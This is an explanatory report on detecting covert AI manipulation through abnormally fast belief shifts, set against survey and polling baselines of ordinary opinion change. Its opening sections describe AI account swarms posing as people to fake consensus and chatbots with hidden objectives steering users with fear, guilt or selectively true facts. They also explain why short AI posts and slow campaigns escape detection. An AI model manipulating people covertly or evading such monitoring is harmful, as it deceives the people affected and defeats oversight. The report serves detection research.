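# Detecting unusually rapid belief shifts as a signal of manipulation by AI

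## What the warning sign is and what must be inferred from it

Monitoring belief shifts is a proposed way to detect covert influence by artificial intelligence (AI). A belief shift is a measured change in what a person or population says it believes or favours between two points in time. Investigators would compare that change with the baseline rate, which is how much and how often opinions change over a given period without covert influence. A change much faster than the baseline would be a reason to suspect AI manipulation, in which an AI system covertly steers someone's beliefs or choices toward an aim hidden from that person. In principle, investigators could notice the effect without identifying any machine-written message.

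### Why look at beliefs instead of messages

*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) makes the case most directly. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and an LLM agent is one that runs an account or carries out tasks by itself. The paper argues that a group of agents can join an online debate as if they were ordinary people. Each post looks unremarkable, and the influence is visible only when the posts are taken together. The paper cites evidence that people trying to tell AI text from human text are right 50 to 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

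*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of reader reviews on Amazon, traces that range to six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged self-presentations, some of them AI-written. It also cites earlier findings that training raises accuracy only to about 55%, but that people who use language models daily for their own writing recognise AI-written non-fiction well.

Software now recognizes AI-written text far better than the average reader does, at least on long texts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave leading AI models one document at a time, with a plain instruction and no tools. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. However, the documents averaged 751 words, and a typical social media post is much shorter.

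Short AI-written texts remain hard to detect. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested three detectors on passages of 10 to 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). With each detector set to wrongly flag 5% of human passages, the best caught 59% of AI passages at 200 tokens and about 11% at 10. Detectors of this type average a small statistical difference over all the tokens. The number of tokens they need grows with the inverse square of that difference, so they need four times as much text when the difference is half as large. The three detectors ran on small, older models, so a detector running on a frontier model might do better. But a detector trained on social media also did poorly in *CrisisFake* (2026), a test on posts about disasters, where it flagged 39.0% of the AI posts and 37.8% of the human ones.

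He and colleagues' premise is therefore out of date for essays but still sound for short posts. Even with better detectors, AI authorship would not prove a hidden aim. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers recognised only 43.0% of posts that a model had refined or extended. A detector that caught all of these posts would not have found any manipulation.

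### Two settings

The accounts discussed so far pose as people. Someone talking to a chatbot, by contrast, knows that a machine is writing but may not know its aim. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 participants seek advice from a model that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective, and measured how far each person's belief moved toward that objective. In this setting, belief shifts are measured for each person individually, and the company that runs the chatbot has a full record of what the chatbot wrote.

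In the population setting, the worry is a covert influence operation, an organised effort to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns of swarms of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities and memories, which coordinate toward a goal, vary their tone and adapt to the reactions they get. Such a swarm could create the illusion that most people already agree, which the paper calls synthetic consensus, and people often adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think. The evidence in this setting is a poll average or a count of posts for and against something, with no transcript of the persuasion. Many of the people whose opinions change may never have read a post by an AI account, since they could have been persuaded by a friend who did.

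### Where the proposal appears

For the population setting, He et al. list three kinds of signal that "merit investigation" once nothing in a single post looks suspicious. Two are the timing of accounts' posts and the shape of the networks the accounts form. The third is "collective trajectory anomalies", cases "where population-level belief shifts deviate from expected dynamics". The researchers add that detection would have to work in near-real time, because opinions in their simulations settled within a few rounds of discussion.

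He and colleagues make the proposal only in that one phrase, and do not define the expected dynamics, set a threshold or test a detector. For this phrase, they cite *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier to block text completions that describe injuries, then hardened it against people hired to find its failures. After the training, those people needed 26 minutes to find a failure with the help of a software tool, up from 13 before. The paper does not study opinions or how they develop over time, so it supplies no tested method for spotting an abnormal belief shift. The citation may be a slip, or a loose pointer to work on robustness.

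The simulations do not supply a baseline for real populations either. He and colleagues measured how AI agents changed opinion by running the same population of simulated people, who were also language models, with and without the agents, so they knew the baseline exactly. A platform or pollster has no agent-free run for comparison. In the simulations, the same 80 agents had large effects on some topics and almost none on others, and He and colleagues warn that a threshold tuned on one topic may fail on another.

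Schroeder and colleagues, who published in *Science* four months earlier, make a similar proposal, but it concerns posts rather than beliefs. They want platforms to scan continuously for improbable coordination between accounts and for "narrative-alignment drifts", which seems to mean accounts gradually converging on the same story. Neither requires measuring what the public believes. A press summary, the Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, describes the aim as detecting "statistically unlikely consensus". That is closer to an alarm based on beliefs, though a consensus can be unlikely without having formed quickly. Schroeder and colleagues also acknowledge the obvious difficulty that real grassroots activity often comes in bursts.

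The most developed version is older and comes from research on recommender systems, the software that picks what a feed shows. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed that designers estimate, before releasing a recommender, how it would change users' preferences. They compare this with "natural preference shifts", which are the changes the same users would undergo if the feed were random. Their score measures, at each step, how much more users value the items they chose under their actual preferences than they would under the natural ones, and adds up these differences. A large total means that the recommender has shifted users' preferences toward what it shows them, and Carroll and colleagues would flag it for investigation.

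Carroll and colleagues tested this measure on simulated users. A recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for one that looked only at the next click. But users whose preferences had evolved naturally would have valued its choices at −1.09, against 2.01 for the short-sighted system. The measure therefore identified the system that had shifted users' preferences most. The setting was favourable, since the simulation was built so that manipulation would be rewarded, and Carroll and colleagues concede that their method will also penalise harmless changes. The method measures how far users end up from where they would otherwise have gone, regardless of speed, so a slow drift to the same place could trigger it too.

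### Belief, persuasion and manipulation

A belief is something a person takes to be true, and an opinion is a position for or against something. Researchers often measure both on a scale from 0 to 100, and the choice of scale affects what counts as a shift. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) stresses that an AI can strengthen or weaken a belief without changing which side a person is on. For example, someone who moves from 60 to 90 would still answer yes to a yes-or-no question, while a much smaller move from 45 to 55 would change the answer from no to yes.

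Persuasion is any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), divides it by method. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, is open about its goal, and succeeds only if the reasons survive the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. Smith and colleagues, whose definition of AI manipulation is given at the start of this report, emphasise concealment instead. The two definitions mostly cover the same cases, because an AI that hides its aim is not open about its goal. Neither definition includes how much or how quickly a belief changes.

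An honest argument can change someone's mind in minutes. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. In the first experiment, with 1,092 participants, the AI argued for the theory with some and against it with others. Average belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 in the first group and fell by 12.1 in the second, a difference in size well within chance. But 16% of the people who heard the case against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. If an alarm flagged every change that large, and the two groups were equal in size, about 70% of the people flagged would be ones who had heard the case against the theory.

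Checking the facts would not always distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion either. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate claims, it still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by about 4.6 points on average, partly by selecting true facts and leaving out their context.

### The four inferences

An investigator who sees a jump in a series of measurements has to establish four things, in order, before concluding that AI manipulation occurred.

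1. **The measured change is real.** A new question wording, a different sample or a misread post can produce a jump on paper, and so can AI accounts that the count mistakes for people.
2. **It exceeds the baseline rate.** This fails if nobody knows how fast this particular opinion normally moves, or if the monitor watches so many opinions that some are bound to jump by chance.
3. **AI influence caused it.** A news event, an ordinary campaign or a real grassroots movement can have the same effect at the same moment.
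4. **That influence was manipulative.** An accurate argument, openly made, can move people just as far.

A false positive is an alarm raised when no manipulation caused the shift, and an error at any of the four steps can produce one. For example, an investigator may be right about the first three steps but wrong about the last, because the AI changed many minds quickly by telling people something true. An investigator who is 80% sure of each step, given the ones before it, should be only 41% sure of the conclusion, because the probabilities multiply.

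The alarm can also miss manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm in the process of manipulation, which is present in every attempt, from the harm in its outcome. An attempt that changes nobody's mind produces no belief shift to detect, and a slow attempt may change beliefs without a rapid shift. *Approximating the Mathematical Structure of Psychodynamics* (2025), a speculative preprint that suggests monitoring people's mental dynamics for AI attacks, predicts that most such attacks will be subtle and lists "gradual shifts in beliefs" among them. Schroeder and colleagues likewise expect AI swarms to embed themselves in communities and try to influence them over long periods.

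Better data would help with the first three inferences, which concern quantities and causes. The fourth is harder to draw from belief data alone. Akbulut and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations with participants in Britain, the United States and India. In one version they also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. On public policy questions, it used those tactics in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal. Both versions changed beliefs more than written information cards did, but the difference between the two was not significant. In finance and health, the version told to use the tactics came out ahead on some measures. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an analysis of 1,035 advice conversations, similarly found no correlation between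 manipulative strategies and the size of the shift.

Akbulut and colleagues compared tactics, but the model had a hidden aim in both versions, so their comparison doesn't show whether concealment itself makes shifts larger. Smith and colleagues' experiment suggests that it might. Some of their participants saw notices during the conversation that named the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives, and they moved 78% less toward its objective than the rest. If exposing manipulation reduces its effect this much, a large shift is some evidence that the aim stayed hidden. The strength of that evidence is unclear, because the experiment compared a manipulative adviser with and without the notices, while an alarm would have to distinguish a manipulative adviser from an honest one.

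## How often a person's opinions change without manipulation

Before treating a person's belief shift as suspicious, an investigator has to know how much that person's answers would have varied anyway. The best evidence comes from panel surveys, which ask the same people the same questions in several rounds, called waves. A poll that draws a new sample each time can show that support for a policy rose by five points, but not who changed. Five people in a hundred may have switched from no to yes, or 20 may have switched to yes while 15 switched to no. A panel records each person's answers over time, so researchers can count switches in both directions.

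### Two models of a changing answer

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, set out two models of how such a sequence arises. In the active updating model, a person starts from the previous answer and adds whatever has come up since:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

Here yₜ is the answer in wave t, and vₜ stands for new considerations, such as a news story or a friend's argument. Each answer is the starting point for the next, so a change lasts until something else reverses it.

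In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed level, U, which formed before the study began:

yₜ = U + vₜ

Now vₜ is a temporary deviation. A news story can affect a person's answer in one wave, but by the next wave the person has returned to U. It also includes measurement error, such as misreading the question.

Neither equation limits the size of vₜ, so both models allow a jump of any size between two interviews. Telling the models apart takes a third interview. Suppose someone rates their support for a policy at 40 out of 100 in wave 1 and at 70 in wave 2. Under active updating, the best forecast for wave 3 is 70, the person's current level of support. Under settled dispositions, 40 and 70 are equally good measurements of the same fixed level, so the best forecast is their average, 55.

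One person's third answer settles little, since it contains a deviation of its own. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimate, across all respondents, how much weight each of the two earlier answers deserves:

expected y₃ = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁]

φ (phi) is the weight on the more recent answer. It equals 0.5 if dispositions are settled and rises toward 1 if people update. β is the consistency of the answers, which is 0 if people answer at random, and α is a constant that absorbs any movement common to everyone. Suppose a thousand people all answered 40 and then 70, and their third answers average 58. If α is 0 and β is 1, then 70φ + 40(1 − φ) = 58, so φ is 0.6. Their average has fallen almost to the 55 that the settled dispositions model predicts.

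### Results from the General Social Survey

Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Between 2006 and 2014, the survey ran three panels and interviewed the members of each three times over four years. The items covered opinions about subjects such as abortion, race and free speech, as well as habits such as going to church. For 75 of the items, about 40%, they found no sign of updating. Most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6.

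One of Kiley and Vaisey's examples shows how few switches last. The survey asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered in all three waves, 257 switched sides between the first and the second. If every switch had been temporary, about half of the switchers, 129 people, would have given their new answer in wave 3 by chance. In fact, 147 did. They take the 18 extra people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change.

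That count is probably too low, because some people who changed for good would also be among the 129. If 37 people had changed for good, and half of the other 220 happened to repeat their new answer, the total would again be 147. Even by this higher estimate, about 86% of the switches were temporary or mistaken. This question also showed more updating than three-quarters of the items.

Kiley and Vaisey counted lasting changes among fewer than 1% of respondents on most items, and among no more than 5% on any item. A more generous count doubles these figures for yes-or-no questions.

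The follow-up paper, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), reports results for "more than 500 questions". These are the same 183 items, analysed separately in each panel to give 536 sets of data. The new method uses all three of a person's answers instead of only forecasting the last. If people's dispositions are settled, each answer is equally likely to be the odd one out. If people update their views, the second answer should be closer to the first and third than those two are to each other.

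The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71% of the data sets and the active updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. The active updating model fitted better in every panel for only three items: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun item is a useful check on the method because a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it. The follow-up shows that the original result does not depend on one statistical technique. It uses the same data, so it provides no evidence about other countries or longer periods.

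### Why the same person gives different answers

The political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The correlation between their answers was weak, and it was almost the same over four years as over two. If opinions had changed gradually, the four-year correlation would have been clearly weaker. In 1964 Converse proposed that many respondents had no real opinion on these issues and chose answers almost at random, while a smaller group held firm views. Political scientists call answers given without a real opinion "nonattitudes".

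Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, argued that when a question or its answer categories are vague, a person whose view hasn't changed may choose "agree" one year and "disagree" the next. Achen estimated the size of this measurement error, applied the estimate to the earlier findings, and concluded that it accounted for nearly all the inconsistency. A third account, which Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) trace to John Zaller and Stanley Feldman, is that people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind.

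Why people's survey answers change is still disputed. PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate* describes recent research in which about 23% of answers changed when people were asked again. It compares this with a 1948 study of voters in Elmira, some of whom named a different vote choice a month later. The midpoint of the estimates for that group was 22%. According to PPC Land, the researchers tested both nonattitudes and measurement error, and neither explained the pattern. Some of the voters in 1948 may have truly changed their minds.

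Kiley and Vaisey's results partly support Achen. When they combined related questions, such as six on abortion, into a single score, the averaging removed noise and made people's responses more consistent, but the estimated amount of updating stayed the same. However, people seem to have no stable opinion on some items. Answers to questions about racial stereotypes, for example, showed almost no consistency from wave to wave.

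The three accounts have different implications for detecting manipulation. If the question is at fault, asking several questions on the same topic will give a more stable measure. If the person has no opinion, there was no belief to shift. The third account makes manipulation hardest to detect, because a covert message could change an answer just by bringing one consideration to mind, and the change would look exactly like ordinary fluctuation.

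Answers also vary over intervals too short for much real change. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) compares people's answers to the same General Social Survey items two weeks apart. The correlation between the two sets of answers should equal the item's reliability (the share of variation in answers that reflects real differences between people) multiplied by the stability of the underlying attitude. The correlations were slightly higher than published estimates of reliability alone, which suggests little true change in two weeks, though some people may have raised the correlations by remembering their first answers.

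Even so, some individual answers move a long way. In *Network-Normative Belief Updating in High-Dimensional Ideological Space* (2026), about 1,200 UK residents gave their views on ten issues twice, roughly two days apart, and some moved several steps on a single issue. Part of the sample saw opinion-poll results in between, so not all of this movement was noise. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), only 5 of 52 participants answered a set of repeated moral scenarios the same way every time. Their answers were less stable on the controversial scenarios, and a covert campaign would probably choose controversial subjects.

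Reliability determines how large a jump noise can produce. If a person's true position does not change, the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of

s√(2(1 − r))

where s is the standard deviation of answers across the population and r is the reliability. Take a scale from 0 to 100 on which s is 25. Kiley and Vaisey cite a reliability above 0.9 for gun ownership, but perhaps as low as 0.5 for confidence in the leaders of major companies. At 0.9, the difference has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and if errors follow a bell curve, only 2.5% of people will appear to move by more than 25 points. At 0.5, the standard deviation is 25 points, and 32% of people will appear to move that far. An alarm with one threshold for every question would mostly flag the badly measured ones.

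### Evidence of lasting change from longer panels

Philipp Lersch objected in 2023 that four years may be too short to see people change. He used panels from five countries that followed people for 3 to 36 years. In his model, each person has a starting level and a personal rate of change, so their opinions follow a straight line with temporary deviations around it. According to Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, 297 of the 428 items fitted Lersch's model best, 112 fitted the settled dispositions model, none fitted the active updating model, and the rest were unclear.

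Lersch attributes the lasting changes to life transitions, in which people enter new roles and surroundings and their views adapt. Lasting changes contradict the idea that adults' views return to a fixed level, but these were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is less than 2 points. Edelmann and colleagues point out that Lersch did not measure the effect of the transitions directly.

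*Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) measured how political views change after marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement. It used 40 political outcomes from four long panels in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and compared people who went through each transition with similar people who had not over the same period. The median effect was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Starting work was the main exception, with shifts of 0.08 to 0.10 on some questions about immigration. Lersch seems to be right that adults make lasting changes, but these six transitions explain few of the changes on political questions.

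Keskintürk's data also show how much individual answers move with no known manipulation. Keskintürk fitted a line to each person's answers on each question and measured how far it rose or fell in total. The median change was 0.14 on the same 0-to-1 scale. A third of the lines changed by more than 0.25, and nearly a tenth by more than 0.50. These figures include noise, since a line fitted to a handful of unreliable answers will rarely be flat.

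Edelmann and colleagues analysed 609 items from seven panels and divided the variation in answers into three parts. Stable differences between people typically accounted for 55 to 70% of the variation, temporary fluctuation and error for 22 to 37%, and lasting change within people for only 3 to 8%. But their method assumes that people change along a straight line. A sudden, lasting jump, which an alarm for manipulation would need to detect, fits a straight line poorly, so the method would count part of it as temporary fluctuation.

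### Who changes most, and on which questions

Young adults make more lasting changes on some subjects. Kiley and Vaisey found a clear age difference on 22 of the 108 items that showed any updating, and on most of these, younger people updated more. Evidence of updating disappeared after age 30 on whether one is liberal or conservative and whether other people can be trusted. Older people updated more on eight items, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people may not consider until later in life.

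In the General Social Survey, Edelmann and colleagues found that on over 80% of items, lasting change accounted for more of the variation among people without a college degree than among those with one, though usually by a small margin. In Keskintürk's study, much of the effect of starting work on people's opinions came from those with little interest in politics.

The subject of the question makes a larger difference. Confidence in the people running the executive branch of the US government had the highest φ of all 183 items. In the panel that ran from 2008 to 2012, the president changed between the first two waves, and φ was 0.95. In the panel that fell entirely within Barack Obama's presidency, it was 0.57. People in the 2008 panel changed their answers because they were judging a different government, and an alarm that did not account for the election would have flagged them.

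Heavily publicised issues can also produce real updating. Answers to all six questions on gay rights showed updating, during years when leading politicians were changing their positions on same-sex marriage. Support for legalising marijuana was also rising, but the panels show only weak updating on that issue, and Kiley and Vaisey attribute most of the rise to younger people replacing older ones. Most questions on gender roles, civil liberties and race showed no updating.

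Changes in what people do in public last longer than changes in private opinion, probably because other people help to sustain them. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there, and the friends are a reason to return. Vaisey and Kiley found signs of active updating in half of the data sets on religious behaviour. However, Edelmann and colleagues list religious identification among the items with the least lasting change.

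Party identification showed more updating than any other political item at all ages. Even so, Kiley and Vaisey found that no more than 5% of respondents made a lasting change in it between interviews two years apart. The question has seven steps from Democrat to Republican, so this figure includes both people who switched parties and people who only became stronger or weaker supporters of the same party. A lasting change of party within two years is therefore unusual for any one person. But in a panel of 10,000 people, even a 1% rate would produce 100 such changes without any covert influence.

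### Consequences for an alarm on individuals

When people's dispositions are settled, random variation in their answers looks more rapid the more often a monitor measures them. Differences between two answers tend to grow with the time between them under active updating, but not under settled dispositions, where both answers vary around the same level. A random difference of 10 points between interviews two years apart amounts to 5 points a year, while the same difference between interviews two days apart amounts to 5 points a day, which is 365 times as fast. An alarm based on speed can account for this by comparing each change with the changes that normally occur over the same interval.

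The monitor also needs a suitable baseline for measuring change. If someone's earlier answers were 50, 45, 55 and 30, a new answer of 60 is 30 points above the last one but only 15 above their average. For most of the items that Kiley and Vaisey studied, the average is the better guide to the person's opinion.

The most useful step after a jump in someone's opinion is to ask them again. If the item is reliable, a larger jump is less likely to come from a misread question, but its size doesn't show whether the change will last. In the abortion example, about 14% of the people who switched had changed for good, on the more generous estimate. The share rose to 25% among those who gave the new answer again in wave 3, because half of the temporary switchers (110 of 220) did not repeat it. Most of the people who pass a third measurement have therefore still not changed for good.

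Surveying people more times makes it easier to tell whose opinions have changed, but only within limits. In *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data to understand individual belief change*, Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026) simulated panel surveys in which they knew who had changed, then tried to identify those people from their answers. In simulations modelled on three real survey questions, they identified between 36% and 61% of the people who had changed, even though they knew how common and how large the changes were. Across 360 other scenarios, the range was 8% to 74%, and accuracy rose with the number of survey waves and the reliability of the question.

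Keskintürk and colleagues also show that very different patterns of opinion change can produce similar data. They simulated a million possible processes behind the answers on marijuana, and 911 closely matched the real data. In some of these, many people changed their opinions a little, while in others a few people changed a lot. An alarm for large individual jumps would therefore miss a campaign that nudged many people slightly.

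Waiting for another measurement rules out the near-real-time detection that He and colleagues called for. Kiley and Vaisey note that even short-term changes in attitude may affect short-term behaviour, so a campaign that moved voters for only one week could succeed if it was the week of the election. A monitor that classified every reversal as noise would miss such a campaign.

A test for persistence would also miss a campaign that moved everyone's opinion by the same amount. In Kiley and Vaisey's equation, such a shift changes the constant α and leaves φ unchanged. To detect the shift, a monitor would have to look at the average opinion of the whole population.

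## How fast a population's opinions change without manipulation

A population's average opinion is much steadier than individual answers, because people who move toward yes for no lasting reason are largely offset by others who move toward no. *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988) examined 80 policy questions that American pollsters had asked twice, a few weeks or months apart. Support in the first poll accounted for 85% of the variation in support across questions in the second.

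### Baseline rates

Page and Shapiro collected 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had repeated in identical words between 1935 and the late 1980s. They counted only changes of at least 6 percentage points, roughly the amount needed to rule out chance in who was interviewed. On 58% of the questions, opinion never moved that far. The other questions showed 556 significant changes, of which 44% were smaller than 10 points and only 13% reached 20 points, usually over many years. Their first count, from 1982, covered 613 questions up to 1979 and found no significant change on about half of them.

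Barabas objects in *Reassessing Public Opinion Stability* that the 6-point rule ignores how many people each poll interviewed, and that smaller changes can be significant. So opinion on some of the "unchanged" questions may have changed slightly.

These figures do not show how fast opinions changed, which is what an alarm would respond to. Page and Shapiro's 1992 book *The Rational Public* defines a change as abrupt if its rate is 10 points a year or more, according to a summary by the blogger marieljohn (2010). By that definition, 41% of the 556 changes were abrupt. The share is high partly because, as with individuals, small changes look fast when the measurements are close together. For example, a 6-point change in six months counts as abrupt even though a 15-point change over two years does not.

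Besides running its panels, the General Social Survey has put the same questions to new samples of Americans since 1972, which gives a more regular record. *An Almost Generation of Attitude Change As Captured in the GSS* (Davis, 1997) tracks 51 measures of attitudes and habits through five periods, spaced about five years apart. Nine of the measures barely changed. The other 42 typically moved by about 3 points from one period to the next, and only 9 of their 168 shifts exceeded 10 points. Small shifts tended to continue in the same direction. Over the two decades, the median measure moved by 6 points and the top quarter by 11 or more.

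*Is There Real Opinion Change?* (1994), by the survey's co-director Tom Smith, analysed 137 series of answers that covered 15 years on average. About a third showed no significant change. The series with a steady trend moved by an average of 1.1 points a year, and only 6% of them moved faster than 2.5 points a year.

Among about 2,600 intervals of one or two years, Smith found 36 exceptions, jumps of at least 10 points in one year or 15 points in two. That is 1.4%, so applying the same test to 200 questions should produce about three alarms a year without any manipulation. Changes in how the survey questions were asked explain up to a third of the jumps.

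Two later collections cover more questions. *A New Compendium of Trends in the General Social Survey, 1972–2018* (Hout, 2020) compares trends in 276 measures. *Beyond the Thermostat* (Coggins, Stimson and colleagues, 2018) combines 364 poll questions, asked 7,693 times in total, into 66 series on separate issues. Lasting movement in one direction was rare. The main examples were support for equal rights for Black people, women and gay people, which rose by about four to seven points a decade.

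Judgements about current politics change much faster than policy preferences. Smith reports that presidential approval occasionally swings by 12 to 16 points between polls a week or two apart. The share of people who name a given issue as the country's most important problem can change by 20 points in a month. Voting intentions also swing widely. Gelman and King recall in *Party Competition and Media Messages in U.S. Presidential Elections* that Michael Dukakis led the polls by 17 points at one point in the 1988 campaign and lost by 8.

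| Measure (all from the United States) | Time between measurements | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,128 policy questions, 1935 to late 1980s | Weeks to decades | Under 6 points on 58% of questions; 13% of the significant changes reached 20 points | Page and Shapiro |
| 42 General Social Survey measures, 1972–1994 | About 5 years | Lower quartile 1.1 to 1.7 points, median 2.2 to 4.0, upper quartile 4.4 to 5.8, largest 14.5 | Davis |
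| General Social Survey series with a steady trend | 1 year | 1.1 points on average; 6% above 2.5 | Smith |
| General Social Survey questions, 1972–1991 | 1 or 2 years | 1.4% of intervals had a jump of 10 points in one year or 15 in two; largest 27.1 | Smith |
| Support for equal rights | 10 years | About 4 to 7 points | Coggins and colleagues |
| Presidential approval | 1 or 2 weeks | Occasionally 12 to 16 points | Smith |
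| Most important problem facing the country | 1 month | Sometimes 20 points or more | Smith |

An alarm therefore needs a separate baseline for each kind of question. A 12-point move in two weeks is within the known range for presidential approval, but on a policy question it would be more than a typical trend moves in a decade.

The table may not apply to every country. *The Rational Public?*, a Canadian test of Page and Shapiro's argument, found that opinion in Canada between 1941 and 2001 was about as stable as in the United States. Opinion on foreign policy in France, Germany and Italy fluctuated somewhat more during the Cold War. The baselines also cover only issues that interested pollsters, and Coggins and colleagues point out that many others never appear in surveys. A monitor that began tracking one of those would have no history to compare it with.

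### Shocking events

Gallup recorded its largest rally in support for a president after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In a poll that ended the day before the attacks, 51% of Americans approved of the job George W. Bush was doing. In a poll on 14 and 15 September, 86% did, a rise of 35 points in about a week. Approval reached 90% a week later, then fell by an average of about 1.6 points a month to 68% in November 2002.

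Other rallies have been smaller, and their length is hard to predict. In Gallup's list, a 14-point rise after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 lasted 8 weeks, and an 18-point rise when the American-led attack on Iraq began in January 1991 lasted 41 weeks. Bill Clinton's approval rose by 10 points when a scandal broke in January 1998. An investigator who knew about the scandal but not the poll might well have predicted a fall.

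Events can also affect opinions on subjects that seem unrelated to them. Smith attributes six of the 36 jumps in the General Social Survey to the Gulf War of 1991. Confidence in the military rose by 27.1 points in a year, and confidence in organised religion rose by 14.1. Someone who saw only the second increase and looked for its cause in religious news would have overlooked the war.

An event is a more convincing explanation for a shift in opinion if the people who changed their minds are the ones who had heard about it. In January 1973, the US Supreme Court ruled that women had a constitutional right to abortion. Davis (1979) reports in *Conservative Weather in a Liberalizing Climate* that approval of legal abortion rose by an average of 5.6 points across six questions between the 1972 and 1973 surveys. According to Smith, approval rose only among the 85% of respondents who knew of the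 ruling. Investigators could run the same comparison after any sudden shift if the survey asks people what they have heard.

However, similar events don't always have similar effects. Davis notes that a comparable ruling on the death penalty a year earlier did not change answers to the survey's death penalty question. In 1978, approval of abortion fell by an average of 7 points on three of the six questions, which Davis had not expected.

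Smith found a likely cause for 34 of the 36 jumps, but looked for causes only after seeing the jumps, and concedes that some of the explanations may be wrong. The news nearly always includes something that could have changed people's minds. An investigator who looks for an innocent explanation will therefore usually find one, even when a covert campaign was responsible.

### Cues from parties and experts

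Few people study policies in detail, so many rely on the judgement of someone they trust. Page, Shapiro and Dempsey, in *What Moves Public Opinion?*, compared changes in policy opinions with what television news had broadcast between the polls. Opinion tended to move toward the positions of news commentators, experts and popular presidents, and away from those of special interest groups. It did not tend to move toward the positions of unpopular presidents. These findings are correlations, and Page and colleagues acknowledge that commentators may reflect an existing consensus among the country's elite, in which case the commentary would not be the original cause.

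A party label can be enough for people to judge whether a policy is liberal or conservative. Coggins and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama's health care law. Its central feature came from the conservative Heritage Foundation, and the plan resembled one that the Republican Mitt Romney had introduced in Massachusetts. But Americans saw the law as decidedly liberal because Obama had proposed it and nearly all the votes for it were Democratic.

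A change of government can also change people's poll answers without changing what they want. Coggins and colleagues illustrate this with a policy scale from 0 (most government) to 100 (least), on which Democratic governments set policy at 30 and Republican ones at 70. A third of voters want a policy at 30 or below, a third want one between 30 and 70, and a third want one at 70 or above. A pollster asks whether the government should do more or less than it does now. Under the Democrats, only the first third say "more". If the Republicans take over and nobody's preferred policy changes, the middle third also say "more", and the share doubles from 33% to 67%.

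Real shifts in opinion away from the president's party are gradual, because policy changes slowly and some people think current policy is about right. Of 21 opinion series on issues that regularly divide the parties, 20 moved away from the president's party on average, nearly all by less than one point a year. On ten issues that don't regularly divide the parties, such as education and crime, the shift was not significant.

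National averages can hide faster movements within each party. Hout notes that when the presidency changes hands, average confidence in the executive branch barely moves, but Democrats and Republicans swap positions. Tracking the parties separately would show two sudden shifts in opposite directions. According to marieljohn, Page and Shapiro found that most groups, such as men and women or rich and poor, change their opinions in parallel. Supporters of different parties are the exception, and they diverge in response to what political leaders do. A split along party lines therefore suggests that people are following their leaders, although a covert campaign aimed at one party's supporters could also produce it.

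### New issues

Opinion can move especially far when few people had a view to begin with. A comment published with Smith's article cites estimates by Philip Converse and others of the share of Americans who held stable opinions on particular issues. The estimates ranged from 20% on the government's role in providing utilities and housing to 60% on busing children to desegregate schools.

Public opinion can shift further when fewer people have stable views. Suppose that 20% of people have stable views, evenly split, and the other 80% answer at random. A poll will find 50% support. If half of the people without a stable view then hear an argument in favour and adopt it, support will rise to 70%. If 60% had stable views at the start, persuading half of the rest would raise support only to 60%. The estimates of how many people have stable views concern issues that had been public for some time.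 Even fewer people are likely to have a stable opinion on an issue that has only just reached the news, such as whether to allow AI data centres nearby.

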